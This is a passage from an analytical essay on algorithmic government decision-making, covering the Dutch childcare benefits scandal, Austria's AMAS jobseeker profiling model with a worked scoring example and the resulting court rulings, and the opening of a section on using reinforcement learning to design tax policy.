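Dutch childcare is a private market, and the state subsidises parents so that they can afford it. According to *'Unprecedented injustice'* (Hummel, Yerkes and Bal, 2023), parents who work or study and have a child of 12 or younger apply to the tax office through an online form, giving the provider's hourly rate and their own income. The benefit covers at least a third of the cost, and up to 96 per cent for parents with the lowest incomes. The tax office pays it provisionally and checks the claim one to three years after the end of the tax year. Parents who have received too much must repay the excess.

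For years the tax office often demanded far more than parents had been overpaid. If a parent could not prove that she had met every condition, such as paying her own share of the bill, it decided that she was entitled to nothing for that year and reclaimed the whole benefit. This became known as the all-or-nothing approach. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that from 2004 to 2019 the tax office ordered parents to repay the full benefit, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. The Brussels Times' *Political overshooting in the Dutch polder* adds that there was no hardship clause for individual cases, so officials could not separate fraud from honest mistakes in a complicated scheme.

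The all-or-nothing approach hit poor families hardest because they received the largest benefits. Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €12,000 a year, and neither can prove that it paid the last €300. The family in the lowest income group receives 96 per cent of the bill, or €11,520, and the well-paid family receives a third, or €4,000. If the tax office disallowed only the missing €300, the poorer family would owe €288 and the richer one €100. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would owe the full €11,520 and €4,000. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) also reports fines of up to 100 per cent of the supposed fraud, which could double the debt.

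### How suspicion spread

The tax office used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to give each application a risk score. Caseworkers closely examined the applications with the highest scores and made the decisions, whereas in a system-level bureaucracy, such as the one that fines Dutch drivers, software decides. One of the traits the model used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. DutchNews reports that the tax office admitted subjecting 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

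In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe examined what happened to a suspicion after the tax office recorded it. They used methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions between parts of a system rather than to one faulty part.

They found that several divisions could enter and change risk signals in a central database, each following its own standards. A caseworker who opened a signal could not tell who had registered it, changed it or already acted on it.

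The tax office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. When a new signal came in about someone on the list, a risk model flagged it and passed it to a caseworker. People on the list therefore faced more checks, and each check gave officials another chance to find fraud, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019 the office also used data from the list to train and test its risk models, so the list influenced whom the models flagged.

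Staff also used a tick box to mark certain faulty returns "1x1" before anyone had assessed them, to show that they needed a closer look. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had received wrong information about the mark and took it for proof of fraud, so the parents concerned lost their right to a personal payment plan.

According to DutchNews, officials also shared the details of supposed fraudsters with government departments beyond the tax office, which had devastating consequences for parents' finances and for their children.

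### One family's case

The family below is invented, and its figures are the same as those of the poorer household above. Real parents went through each kind of step, though not all of them went through every kind.

1. A single mother who works as a cleaner claims the benefit for her daughter's nursery. The tax office pays her €960 a month.
2. Two years later a risk model gives her claim a high score. She does not know that the score exists.
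3. A caseworker asks for proof of payment, and she cannot find receipts for €300. The caseworker withdraws the whole year's benefit, and then does the same for two other years with a similar gap. She now owes €34,560.
4. The tax office puts her on its monitoring list. When she makes a small mistake in a later claim, a model flags it and another caseworker opens an investigation.
5. She asks to repay in instalments she can afford. The debt collection centre sees the "1x1" mark and refuses.
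6. She lodges an objection. The tax office pays her no benefit while she waits for the outcome, so she cannot afford the nursery and has to give up her job.
7. She goes to court and loses. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upholds the all-or-nothing approach.

She takes her case to the right court but loses, because the judges share the tax office's reading of the law. A clerk then refuses her request to pay in instalments because of a mark that someone else made for a purpose he has misunderstood, and he has no reason to think it needs correcting.

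### The number of victims and the two inquiries

Bouwmeester gives the early estimate that the tax office wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The early estimate and the number of recognised victims measure different things, since a parent can qualify for redress without having been labelled a fraudster.

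Neither figure includes the children. DutchNews reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though some might have been removed even if their parents had kept the benefit.

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". According to Hummel and colleagues, the committee blamed a complicated system of cash transfers that reacted to minor changes in parents' work and income. The cabinet resigned a month after the report. Hummel and colleagues point out that the committee overlooked the online application, which assumes that every parent can estimate her income for the year and assemble the right information by herself.

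A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, blamed nearly every part of the state. According to DutchNews, it concluded that cabinet and parliament had failed, that government services "acted illegally" and that the legal system had fallen short. Members of parliament had voted for bad laws and not tried to fix them. They and journalists had encouraged each other to demand tougher policy, especially after reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim benefits. Several government services had registered nationality as a risk factor. The Council of State had kept approving the all-or-nothing approach after its disastrous effects were known. The inquiry warned that the same patterns persisted and another scandal could happen at any moment.

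### The digital cage

Arjan Widlak, director of the Dutch research foundation Kafka Brigade, and Rik Peeters, a scholar of public administration, see the scandal as the product of a new kind of bureaucracy. They had set out this idea in their 2018 book *De Digitale Kooi* ("The Digital Cage"), before the scandal became a national crisis.

Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, later applied their ideas to the childcare case. In an infrastructure-level bureaucracy, agencies base decisions on data that they exchange and analyse, internally and with other organisations. Nobody designs or controls the whole network, whereas the designers in a system-level bureaucracy control their own agency's program. Earlier research had often treated burdensome procedures as a hidden policy to discourage people from claiming. Peeters and Widlak argue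 that burdens can also arise because agencies do not understand the reasoning behind their own decisions.

They call the result for the citizen a digital cage. Nouws (2022) defines it as a rigidity of algorithms and information systems through which automation creates "its own reality". In a lecture, Widlak (2018), in *Geen actie zonder reflectie, geen reflectie zonder actie!*, described how people become trapped:

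- *Snowball effect.* A change in one register leads organisations with which the citizen has had no contact to take decisions about her.
- *Correction cascade.* Correcting the register does not undo those decisions. She has to get each organisation to correct its own.
- *Boomerang effect.* An office may notice that an entry is wrong for its purposes and report it. The body that keeps the register judges the report by its own law, may find the entry correct, and the office then has to go on using it.

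An entry in a register, such as an address, can be right for one office and wrong for another. One law may require the address where someone sleeps and another the address where she can receive post, but the offices applying these laws take the address from the same register.

Widlak also described the problem in a note to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2021). Agencies could tell people which data they had used, which organisation had supplied the data and when, but they do not. Citizens therefore have to find the source themselves, and getting the data often takes longer than the period in which they may object. Nobody can assure a citizen that every office has made a correction, because nobody knows where all her data are. Kersing recounts in *The Digital Welfare State* that Mrs Ceylan, a benefit recipient in Rotterdam, told a council committee in 2021 that citizens should be able to see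 every file, notification and note about them.

In Weber's model, one office is responsible for a file and the office above it hears appeals. Raso and Adelmant (2024), in *Bureaucracy*, call bureaucracy "the original machinery of datafication", and they stress that it also assigns each decision to someone with the authority to make it. Linked databases continue to collect data but blur that assignment, because one office records the facts and another makes the decision. An appeal may therefore reach someone who can change the decision but not the record that the next decision will be based on.

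The two cages are also hard to leave for different reasons. Weber expected people to submit to bureaucracy because it was so competent, and he thought officials drew their power from knowing the files. Peeters and Widlak describe agencies that have lost this knowledge. The parents were desperate to escape, so "cage" suits their situation better than "steel shell", a closer translation of Weber's German.

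But parts of the digital cage are older than computers. Widlak's lecture also listed the long-standing failings of bureaucracy: impersonal treatment turns into indifference, standard procedures leave no room for exceptions, and specialised departments do not coordinate. The all-or-nothing approach fits this list. Franz Kafka, after whom the Kafka Brigade is named, died in 1924. His novel *The Trial* describes a man in a world of paper files who never learns what he is accused of. Computers mainly add reach, because an entry can affect decisions at many organisations before anyone has looked at it.

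Widlak's remedies would make government more bureaucratic in Weber's sense. He proposed that no agency should make decisions automatically unless it can also reverse them automatically, and that the state should draw up a "data budget", an inventory of who bases which decisions on whose data. He compared the present situation to 1798, when the Dutch state added up its spending only occasionally and had no budget for weighing one expense against another.

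### Law, model or linked data?

The all-or-nothing approach did the most damage. Without it, a false suspicion would have meant some paperwork for most parents and perhaps the loss of a few hundred euros. The approach also fitted the politics of the time. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces a growing concern with fraud across Dutch welfare schemes from the 1990s, which led to high penalties even for administrative errors.

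Officials may not have been applying the law as written. In the subtitle of *Kafka in de rechtsstaat*, the lawyer Pasman (2021) blames a "reading error". The conduct of the Council of State, the highest administrative court, supports her. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax office could reduce a repayment in proportion to the mistake after all, although parliament had not changed the statute. The court apologised to parents in 2021. For years, officials had uniformly applied a harsh interpretation that the court had approved but the law did not require.

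This explanation supports the view that government AI continues Weber's bureaucracy. The officials followed a general rule and made no exceptions out of pity, much as one would expect from Weber's model. The explanation also supports Mökander and Schroeder's claim that some harms come from consistent enforcement and would remain if the software were fixed. But the all-or-nothing approach failed one of Weber's tests, because a parent who read the statute could hardly have calculated that a missing €300 would cost her €11,520.

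The discriminatory model explains who came under suspicion better than why suspicion did them so much harm. If the tax office had chosen claims to check at random, it would still have ruined families over small mistakes, though fewer of them would have had foreign roots. It also identified some victims without the model. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of around 300 families because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

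The discrimination is also weaker evidence of a break with Weber's bureaucracy than the use of machine learning might suggest. The tax office treated nationality as a sign of fraud, which departed from Weber's rule that officials decide without regard for persons, but officials could have done the same long ago by picking out foreign names from a card index. The newer element was the loop in which the tax office used a list of suspects to train models, which were then used to find more suspects.

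The linked-data explanation is the strongest argument for a break with Weber's model. That model depends on officials having fixed responsibilities and knowing the files, and the explanation describes the loss of both. It also explains why a suspicion could last for years and why staff acted on marks they did not understand. Computable reports that Widlak sees the scandal as more than a problem of the tax office.

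However, the faults that Enbergs and colleagues documented lay largely inside the tax office, where one chain of command could have imposed a common standard or corrected the debt collectors' mistake. Poor coordination between divisions is also an old problem, which Trevelyan's investigators found among Victorian clerks. Enbergs and colleagues themselves equate the three mechanisms with well-known safety problems in other complex systems.

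At least one official did understand what was happening. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had acted reprehensibly towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Her superiors had the power to act on her advice but did not follow it.

Bouwmeester therefore asks why parliament and the courts did not intervene. Parliament can amend or reject a bill before the government acts and question ministers afterwards, and courts can review what officials have done. Bouwmeester argues that weaknesses in these controls helped the scandal arise and last, and compares it with three others in which welfare agencies wrongly pursued large numbers of people.

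| Scandal | Role of software | People or decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Selected claims for checking | About 26,000 parents in the early estimate |
| Norway, NAV | None in Bouwmeester's account | At least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful fraud convictions |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Checked eligibility for unemployment benefit | 34,000 false accusations of fraud |
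| Australia, Robodebt | Matched benefit records with tax returns and raised debts | About 470,000 people |

In Norway, officials applied national rules that conflicted with European law, and some people went to prison as a result. An agency can therefore do this kind of harm without a risk model. In Australia, matching two sets of records was enough to produce wrongful debts on a far larger scale. All four agencies enforced their rules harshly while parliaments and courts failed to restrain them. This comparison supports the legal and political explanation only to a degree, because scholars grouped these cases for their similarities. A fair test would also include agencies that had strict rules or linked databases but avoided a scandal.

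### Redress

The government set up a new agency to assess the parents' cases. Each parent who goes through the full assessment has a personal case handler, who records the parent's own account and, if she is a victim, apologises on the government's behalf. The parent also receives a form explaining, year by year, what happened and how the agency reached its conclusion. The new process gives parents a named official, a file and reasons they can dispute, all of which the earlier process often denied them.

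After a brief first check, the agency did not recognise about 14,740 parents as victims. It recognised them later, after the fuller assessment, when it had more time and information and had heard their side. These parents make up about a third of all recognised victims.

Every recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. The calculation includes compensation for material damage, set at 25 per cent of the amount by which the tax office disadvantaged the parent, and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. By the end of 2025 the agency had finished nearly all the assessments and awarded victims an average of €40,418. According to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), about 60 per cent received exactly €30,000, and total compensation under these arrangements was more than €1.7 billion.

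Some parents suffered losses that these sums do not cover, and their claims for additional damage were still open in March 2026, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. By the end of 2025, parents and other applicants had filed 19,903 objections to the agency's decisions, of which the agency had closed 11,200. It aimed to finish the objections to the main assessments by the end of 2026, but warned that it might miss this target.

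Access to the files also remained contentious. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Geannoteerde Agenda Voortgangsgesprek Stas HT met de Werkgroep Toeslagenadvocaten* (2026) lists a dispute over "all documents relating to the case" as a topic for a meeting with the parents' lawyers on 12 February. The lawyers were due to raise it with Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for redress, who had written the 2017 memo.

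## Predicting jobseekers' chances in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built a statistical model to help decide which unemployed people to train. Austrians know the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS, "labour market chances assistance system") as the "AMS algorithm". The AMS began work on it in 2016, tested it from late 2018 and wanted all its advisers to use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it before then. Its developers published one of its equations with every weight, so anyone can work out a score by hand and see how a prediction differs from a rule.

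### Three groups

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AMS had more and more jobseekers and a stagnating budget. The national Court of Auditors and the government pressed it to become more efficient. The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people who would soon find work anyway or for people with very poor prospects. It therefore planned to spend most on the people in between, and needed a way to identify them.

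In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe the model that their research firm, Synthesis, built for this purpose. It estimates a jobseeker's short-term and long-term chances of finding a job that the state does not subsidise.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Quick placement in a job, few courses |
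| Middle chances | Everyone else | The most intensive support |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Fewer expensive courses, care from outside providers |

Accounts differ on how much support the low group would lose. Allhutter and colleagues write that its members would receive less support and that an external institution would supervise them. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that they could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. The AMS explained in a text for its clients that outside providers would look after people with low chances so that its own advisers had more time for the middle group. Jobseekers under 25 would keep full support whatever their score.

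### How the model produces a percentage

AMAS uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating how likely a yes-or-no outcome is. The steps are these:

1. The developers collect old cases, here from 2015 and 2016, in which they know whether the person found enough work.
2. They describe each person by a few broad categories: sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, type of occupation, employment record and the state of the regional labour market.
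3. A computer procedure gives each category a weight. It chooses the set of weights under which the outcomes that really happened would have been most probable. A positive weight means that people in that category found work more often than people who were otherwise alike.
4. For a new jobseeker, the program adds the weights of all her categories to a fixed starting value. Call the total *s*.
5. It converts *s* into a percentage with the formula *chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))*, where *e* is about 2.718. However large or small *s* is, the result lies between 0 and 100 per cent.

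A total of 0 gives a chance of 50 per cent. A given weight changes a person's chance most when that chance is near 50 per cent, and hardly at all when it is close to 0 or 100.

Holl and colleagues start with a young Austrian man who has only compulsory schooling, works in services, lives in a district with a good labour market and has worked for most of the past four years without registering as unemployed. His starting value is 0.10, which gives him a 52 per cent chance. A completed apprenticeship would add 0.28 and raise his chance to 59 per cent.

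The full system contained 96 such models, one for each combination of short-term or long-term chance, twelve points in a spell of unemployment, and four groups: people with a complete employment record, young adults, people with a "migration background" and people with gaps in their record.

### One jobseeker's score

Suppose that Maria, an invented jobseeker, is 49 and Austrian. She finished an apprenticeship and works in a furniture factory. She has no care duties and no health impairment, and her district belongs to the second of the five types of regional labour market. In the past four years she worked at least three quarters of the time and was unemployed once, for a few weeks. The published equation for the short-term chance at the start of a case gives her this total:

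*0.10 (starting value) − 0.14 (woman) − 0.13 (aged 30 to 49) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + 0.17 (production work) − 0.34 (district) + 0.65 (unemployed in one of the four years) = 0.59*

That is a chance of 64.3 per cent. The table changes one fact about her at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Total | Chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 64.3% | Middle |
| She is a man | 0.73 | 67.5% | High |
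| She is 50 | 0.02 | 50.5% | Middle |
| She has care duties | 0.44 | 60.8% | Middle |
| She took a training course when last unemployed | 0.38 | 59.4% | Middle |
| She has never been unemployed | −0.06 | 48.5% | Middle |
| She was unemployed in three or four of the four years | 1.92 | 87.2% | High |

Turning fifty lowers Maria's predicted chance of finding work by nearly 14 percentage points. Being a woman lowers it by about 3. The weight for care duties applies only to women, so looking after his children doesn't lower a father's predicted chance. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties had been found to make very little difference to men's job prospects.

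However, a lower score can sometimes bring more help. The man with Maria's record is placed in the high group and gets few courses, while she stays in the middle group, where the AMS planned to spend the most. Among people with complete records, the model put 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women in the high group at the start of a case, and 3 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women in the low group. For these people, the difference between the sexes was therefore larger at the upper threshold, where a low score brings more help, than at the lower threshold, where it brings less. The published equation cannot show how much sex or age would affect placement in the low group, because that depends on the long-term chance, which has its own weights.

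The largest weights concern Maria's past, which agrees with a statement by the AMS that a person's previous employment has the strongest influence. Some weights are counterintuitive. She scores far better if she has been out of work almost every year than if she has never been out of work, probably because seasonal workers, such as builders and hotel staff who register every winter, usually have a job to go back to. The weights measure only which traits were correlated with finding work, so the lower score for having taken a course does not necessarily mean that courses do harm. Advisers may have sent people on them who were already struggling.

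### How a prediction differs from a rule

In several respects, AMAS is what Weber would have expected of a modern office. Two people with the same entries get the same score, whatever the adviser thinks of them. Each trait has a few fixed categories, so Holl and colleagues can list every possible result in a table of 81,000 rows, and the program finds the row that matches the jobseeker. Once the developers have calculated the weights, the model runs just as a coded rule does.

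Impersonal calculation may also protect people. Supporters of AMAS told the Austrian Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about public authorities, that advisers had tended to rate jobseekers' chances lower than the software did. A pessimistic adviser could therefore have learned from the score that a client had better prospects than the adviser thought. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have been more cautious to avoid overlooking anyone at risk of long-term unemployment.

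Unlike a rule, the weight of −0.70 is justified by how people aged 50 and over fared in the Austrian labour market. Nobody decided that being 50 ought to count against Maria, in the way that a legislature decides which facts matter for a benefit, and she cannot refute the weight by showing that she is healthy, skilled and willing to move. Even the Dutch grants agency's risk profile used weights that people had set and could have been asked to defend.

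Critics sometimes say that a prediction contains no norm that the person could have obeyed. That is true of AMAS, but it is also true of many ordinary rules, such as the pension age. People still know where they stand under rules of this kind, so someone of 60 can plan for her pension. The weights in AMAS would be strange guidance by comparison. If Maria followed them, she would turn down training courses and register as unemployed every year.

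The stronger objection concerns the reasons Weber expected officials to give, which either cite a norm or weigh means against ends. AMAS applies a norm, because the AMS itself chose to deny the most expensive courses to people with less than a 25 per cent chance of finding work. Rouvroy and Berns argue that such systems do not apply norms.

The score estimates how likely Maria is to find work, but to choose the right means to its end, the AMS needs to know how much taking the course would raise that likelihood. Someone with a 20 per cent chance might reach 40 per cent with good training, while someone with a 50 per cent chance might gain nothing. The AMS relied on its general experience that courses did little for the low group, which the published equation does not test for any individual. The Chamber of Labour in Vienna and Austria's trade union federation commissioned *Die Eignung des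 AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) to examine whether profiling is a suitable way to allocate support.

### What the critics found

Allhutter and colleagues carried out the best-known study of the model before the AMS could introduce it nationally. They analysed eight documents from 2017 to 2019, including the developers' papers, a report by the Court of Auditors and the AMS's replies to official inquiries. They did not interview advisers or jobseekers, because it was not yet clear how the AMS would use the system. They could therefore examine its design and the arguments for it, but only predict its effects.

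The AMS answered charges of discrimination by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers hire fewer women and older people, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. Allhutter and colleagues object that the forecast then helps to decide who gets support. People whom employers already pass over are more likely to land in the low group, receive less training, and stay unemployed, and the developers later use their cases to calculate new weights. The AMS could reply that the middle group also contains many disadvantaged people, who would gain. The ban came before anyone could measure which effect would have been larger.

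Their point about responsibility is harder to answer. Nearly every trait in the model describes the jobseeker, and she can change few of them. Employers' hiring habits help determine the weights, but the score is presented as a fact about her. The law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but the AMS did not use it in the model. With such data, the agency could have looked for firms that never hire anyone over 50 and tried to persuade them to. The AMS chose to look for the causes of unemployment mainly in jobseekers, though neither the statistical method nor the law required this.

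The model's broad categories are another problem. It divides all occupations into "production" and "services", and records health only as impaired or not. Allhutter and colleagues note that women are at a disadvantage in some sectors and in demand in others, but the published equation subtracts the same 0.14 for every woman with a complete record. The older complaint that bureaucratic forms leave out most of a person's life applies fully here. AMAS offers little support for Dunleavy and Margetts's view that newer methods let agencies avoid this loss of detail.

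Holl and colleagues report the model's accuracy on about 440,000 cases with complete records. At the start of a case, the model put 4 per cent of them in the low group and was right in 85 per cent of those cases. It put 32 per cent in the high group and was right in 80 per cent. The 15 per cent error rate in the low group means that roughly 2,600 people found enough work despite a score that would have barred them from the most expensive courses.

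The results were very different for people with gaps in their records. Of about 8,000 such cases in Vienna, the model put 29 per cent in the low group and almost none in the high group on the first day. Among people with complete records, the share in the low group rose to 45 per cent after a year out of work and 65 per cent after two.

Allhutter and colleagues criticise the choice of these figures, which show how often the model was right about the people it placed in a group, but not how many people it should have placed there and missed. Holl and colleagues give no figures for the middle group. The AMS explained that it had set the thresholds so that doubtful cases would tend to fall into that group, where people get the most help. This decision was considerate, but it was also political, because a government that wanted to save more money could have moved the thresholds without changing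 the statistical model.

The Ombudsman Board noted that if the model's pessimistic forecasts kept coming true, the AMS had evidently failed to improve those jobseekers' chances. Allhutter and colleagues add that good support for the low group would make the forecasts less accurate, so an agency that takes pride in accurate forecasts has a subtle incentive to do less for that group.

### The ban and the courts

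In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited AMAS with effect from 1 January 2021, unless the AMS had found a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the authority held that the employment service law set out the agency's general tasks but did not authorise it to profile people. The authority also thought AMAS might breach Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but they were internal instructions, and an adviser could in practice accept the score.

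The dispute then went through three rulings:

- **December 2020.** The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It regarded the score as one source of information for advisers, who made the decision themselves.
- **December 2023.** The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this judgment. It accepted that the AMS had a legal basis for handling the data in general, but not that the advisers' last word settled the matter under Article 22.
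- **September 2025.** The Federal Administrative Court looked at the case again and annulled the ban for good.

The middle ruling matters most for the comparison with bureaucracy. Two weeks earlier, the European Court of Justice had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though a bank employee formally grants or refuses the loan. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test to AMAS. Even if training and guidelines kept advisers from accepting the score unthinkingly, it could still mainly determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back to it.

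Both courts were in effect asking whether the official or the program makes the decision when an official signs off on the program's result. Weber's model assumes that the official with the authority to decide is the one who does. The European judges saw that an organisation can still formally assign decisions to officials after a program has started making them in practice.

In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court concluded that AMS advisers would really decide. PPC Land lists the facts the court relied on. An adviser had to interview the jobseeker before assessing her chances. He could see an explanation of the score and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. He was "authorized or even obliged" to depart from it when he disagreed, and the software could not overwrite his correction. If he and the jobseeker disagreed, he had to record this, and she could complain to an ombudsman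 in the office. Managers could see how often advisers made changes, and step in if an adviser always accepted the score. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* also reports that the court based its decision on the advisers' authority to override the result.

These safeguards restore much of what a bare score lacks: a named official, a record and someone to complain to. They also covered gaps in the data, because advisers were supposed to consider motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which AMAS did not. But the court was judging instructions for a system that had never gone into compulsory use. Advisers were also not entirely free to choose a jobseeker's group. According to AMS training slides (2020), they decided unless an AMS rule fixed the group, as it did for young people, or a further assessment called the "Perspektivencheck"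 gave a different result.

Under the ruling, the model is lawful as long as it does not largely determine what advisers do, yet the AMS wanted to use it to change how advisers spend money. If advisers often depart from the score, much of the planned saving disappears.

By then the question had little practical importance, because the ban had also covered stored data and the AMS had deleted nearly everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). As of 2026, the AMS has won the case but still has no model. An AI model might well predict better, but nobody could work out Maria's score from it with a pocket calculator.

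### Do officials follow the score?

Officials who have the right to overrule a computer may rarely do so, as Poland's experience shows. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Poland gave up the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation rather than a statute laid down which data the system used.

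Swiss caseworkers went to the other extreme and largely ignored software that predicted which programme would help each unemployed person most. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a trial in which a random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the predictions but remained free to choose the programme. The software had little influence even though it came closer than AMAS to estimating what matters, which is how much a programme would help a particular person.

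Officials who rarely override the computer may simply agree with it, so a low override rate does not prove that they have stopped using their own judgement. To find out, researchers would have to ask officials for their own assessment before they see the score. Austria had a little evidence of this kind. The software's supporters said that advisers rated people's chances lower than it did. If so, the two disagreed fairly regularly, and an override rate as low as Poland's would have suggested that advisers were deferring to the software.

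Officials can also correct a score only if they learn something missing from the computer's data. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens in Australia, where a questionnaire is used to estimate each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Many people do not mention mental illness, addiction or violence at home when they first answer it, and so receive too little support. When these problems come out later in conversation, an adviser can have the person reclassified. Considine and colleagues warned that mistakes would last longer once Australia moved most jobseekers to an online service without advisers. They also cite research on Flanders, where advisers could override the model too. It found that, among people who did find work, those born outside Belgium were more than twice as likely as others to have been wrongly classed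 as high risk.

In *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used software that predicted where crimes such as burglary were likely to occur. In Berlin the software strengthened control from above, a pattern they call the "algorithmic cage". In Amsterdam officers treated it as an "algorithmic colleague" and weighed its suggestions against their own professional knowledge. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the norms and expectations of the two organisations, and much less to the technology.

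The finding is evidence against the view that prediction has one fixed effect on bureaucracy, whether perfecting it or dissolving it. But the two police forces are in different countries and differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, and sending a patrol to a street differs from grading a person. If the finding also holds for employment offices, an adviser in one Austrian town could have treated Maria's 64.3 per cent as final while an adviser in the next used it only to start a conversation, depending on how managers treated advisers who disagreed with the computer.

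## Using AI to design tax policy

In the Dutch and Austrian cases, politicians and officials chose the policy and software helped apply it. AI could also help choose the policy. Mökander and Schroeder imagine a state that lets an AI system set its taxes and keep adjusting them to reduce economic inequality. They use this thought experiment to support their claim that some harms of government AI come from systems that work as intended. The closest systems so far are programs that learn to set tax rates for workers in simulated economies.

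### Taxes and the growth of bureaucracy

Weber thought that bureaucracy and taxation depended on each other. In the chapter on bureaucracy, which *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he argued that a state needs a steady income to maintain a permanent staff of officials, and that this requires a stable tax system unless the state can live off land or business profits. Where rulers paid officials in goods, payments became irregular whenever the ruler's power weakened, and officials then took what they needed directly from the people in their districts. Some rulers let an official hand over a fixed sum and keep whatever else he collected, so he gained personally by demanding more.

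Mökander and Schroeder describe how medieval states lacked the information to tax people directly, so they imposed quotas on whole towns and villages and relied on local nobles to collect them. States that wanted to tax each person's income had to build up their administrations, because they needed to know what people earned, apply explicit rules to all of them and coordinate several agencies.

Taxation also suits computers because it already consists of numbers and rules. The Swedish state holds income data digitally, and most people there can file a tax return with a click on their phones.

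### Automating and optimising

The Swedish tax return is an example of automation, in which people decide the rates and software works out what each person owes. In optimisation, people specify the outcome they want and software searches for the rates that will produce it. The legislature then knows what effect it has asked for but not what rule it will get, whereas with automation it knows the rule but may not know what effect it will have.

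In the thought experiment, a country has agreed to reduce economic inequality and argues only about how to do it. Mökander and Schroeder admit that this is unrealistic. They assume it so that they can look for problems that would remain even if the system did exactly what everyone had asked. Before it starts, policymakers have to make three choices:

- *The goal.* They write a formula for the system to maximise. It could include the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything.
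- *The levers.* They decide what the system may change, such as which incomes and assets to tax, the rates, the exemptions and the credits.
- *The data.* They give it access to records of individuals' income and wealth, and of their attitudes and behaviour.

The system would use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned higher rewards. It might raise one tax rate, measure how people respond, and keep the change if inequality falls. It would have to repeat this indefinitely, because the economy and people's habits keep changing.

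Mökander and Schroeder see a scientific advantage in this. The results of an ordinary policy experiment may not hold for other people in other places, whereas this system would experiment on the same population it taxes. They acknowledge that treating citizens as experimental subjects is a drawback.

It would also conflict with Weber's requirement of general rules that apply equally to like cases. To measure the effect of a tax change, the system needs to compare people who face the change with similar people who do not. Two neighbours with the same income might then owe different amounts only because one of them was in a test group. Changing the rate for everyone at once would avoid this, but the system could not then easily separate the effect of the tax from the effect of a recession in the same year.

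The system would also need every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a central database, which is not yet the case even in Sweden. Linking so much personal data would run into privacy law, as the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI did.

### The AI Economist

Simulations avoid these obstacles because no real person pays the tax. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small artificial economy in which both the taxpayers and the tax authority learn by reinforcement. They wanted to address the familiar problem in economics that past data are a poor guide to what a new tax will do, because people change how they work when taxes change.

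The simulation works like this:

1. Four or ten simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action costs effort.
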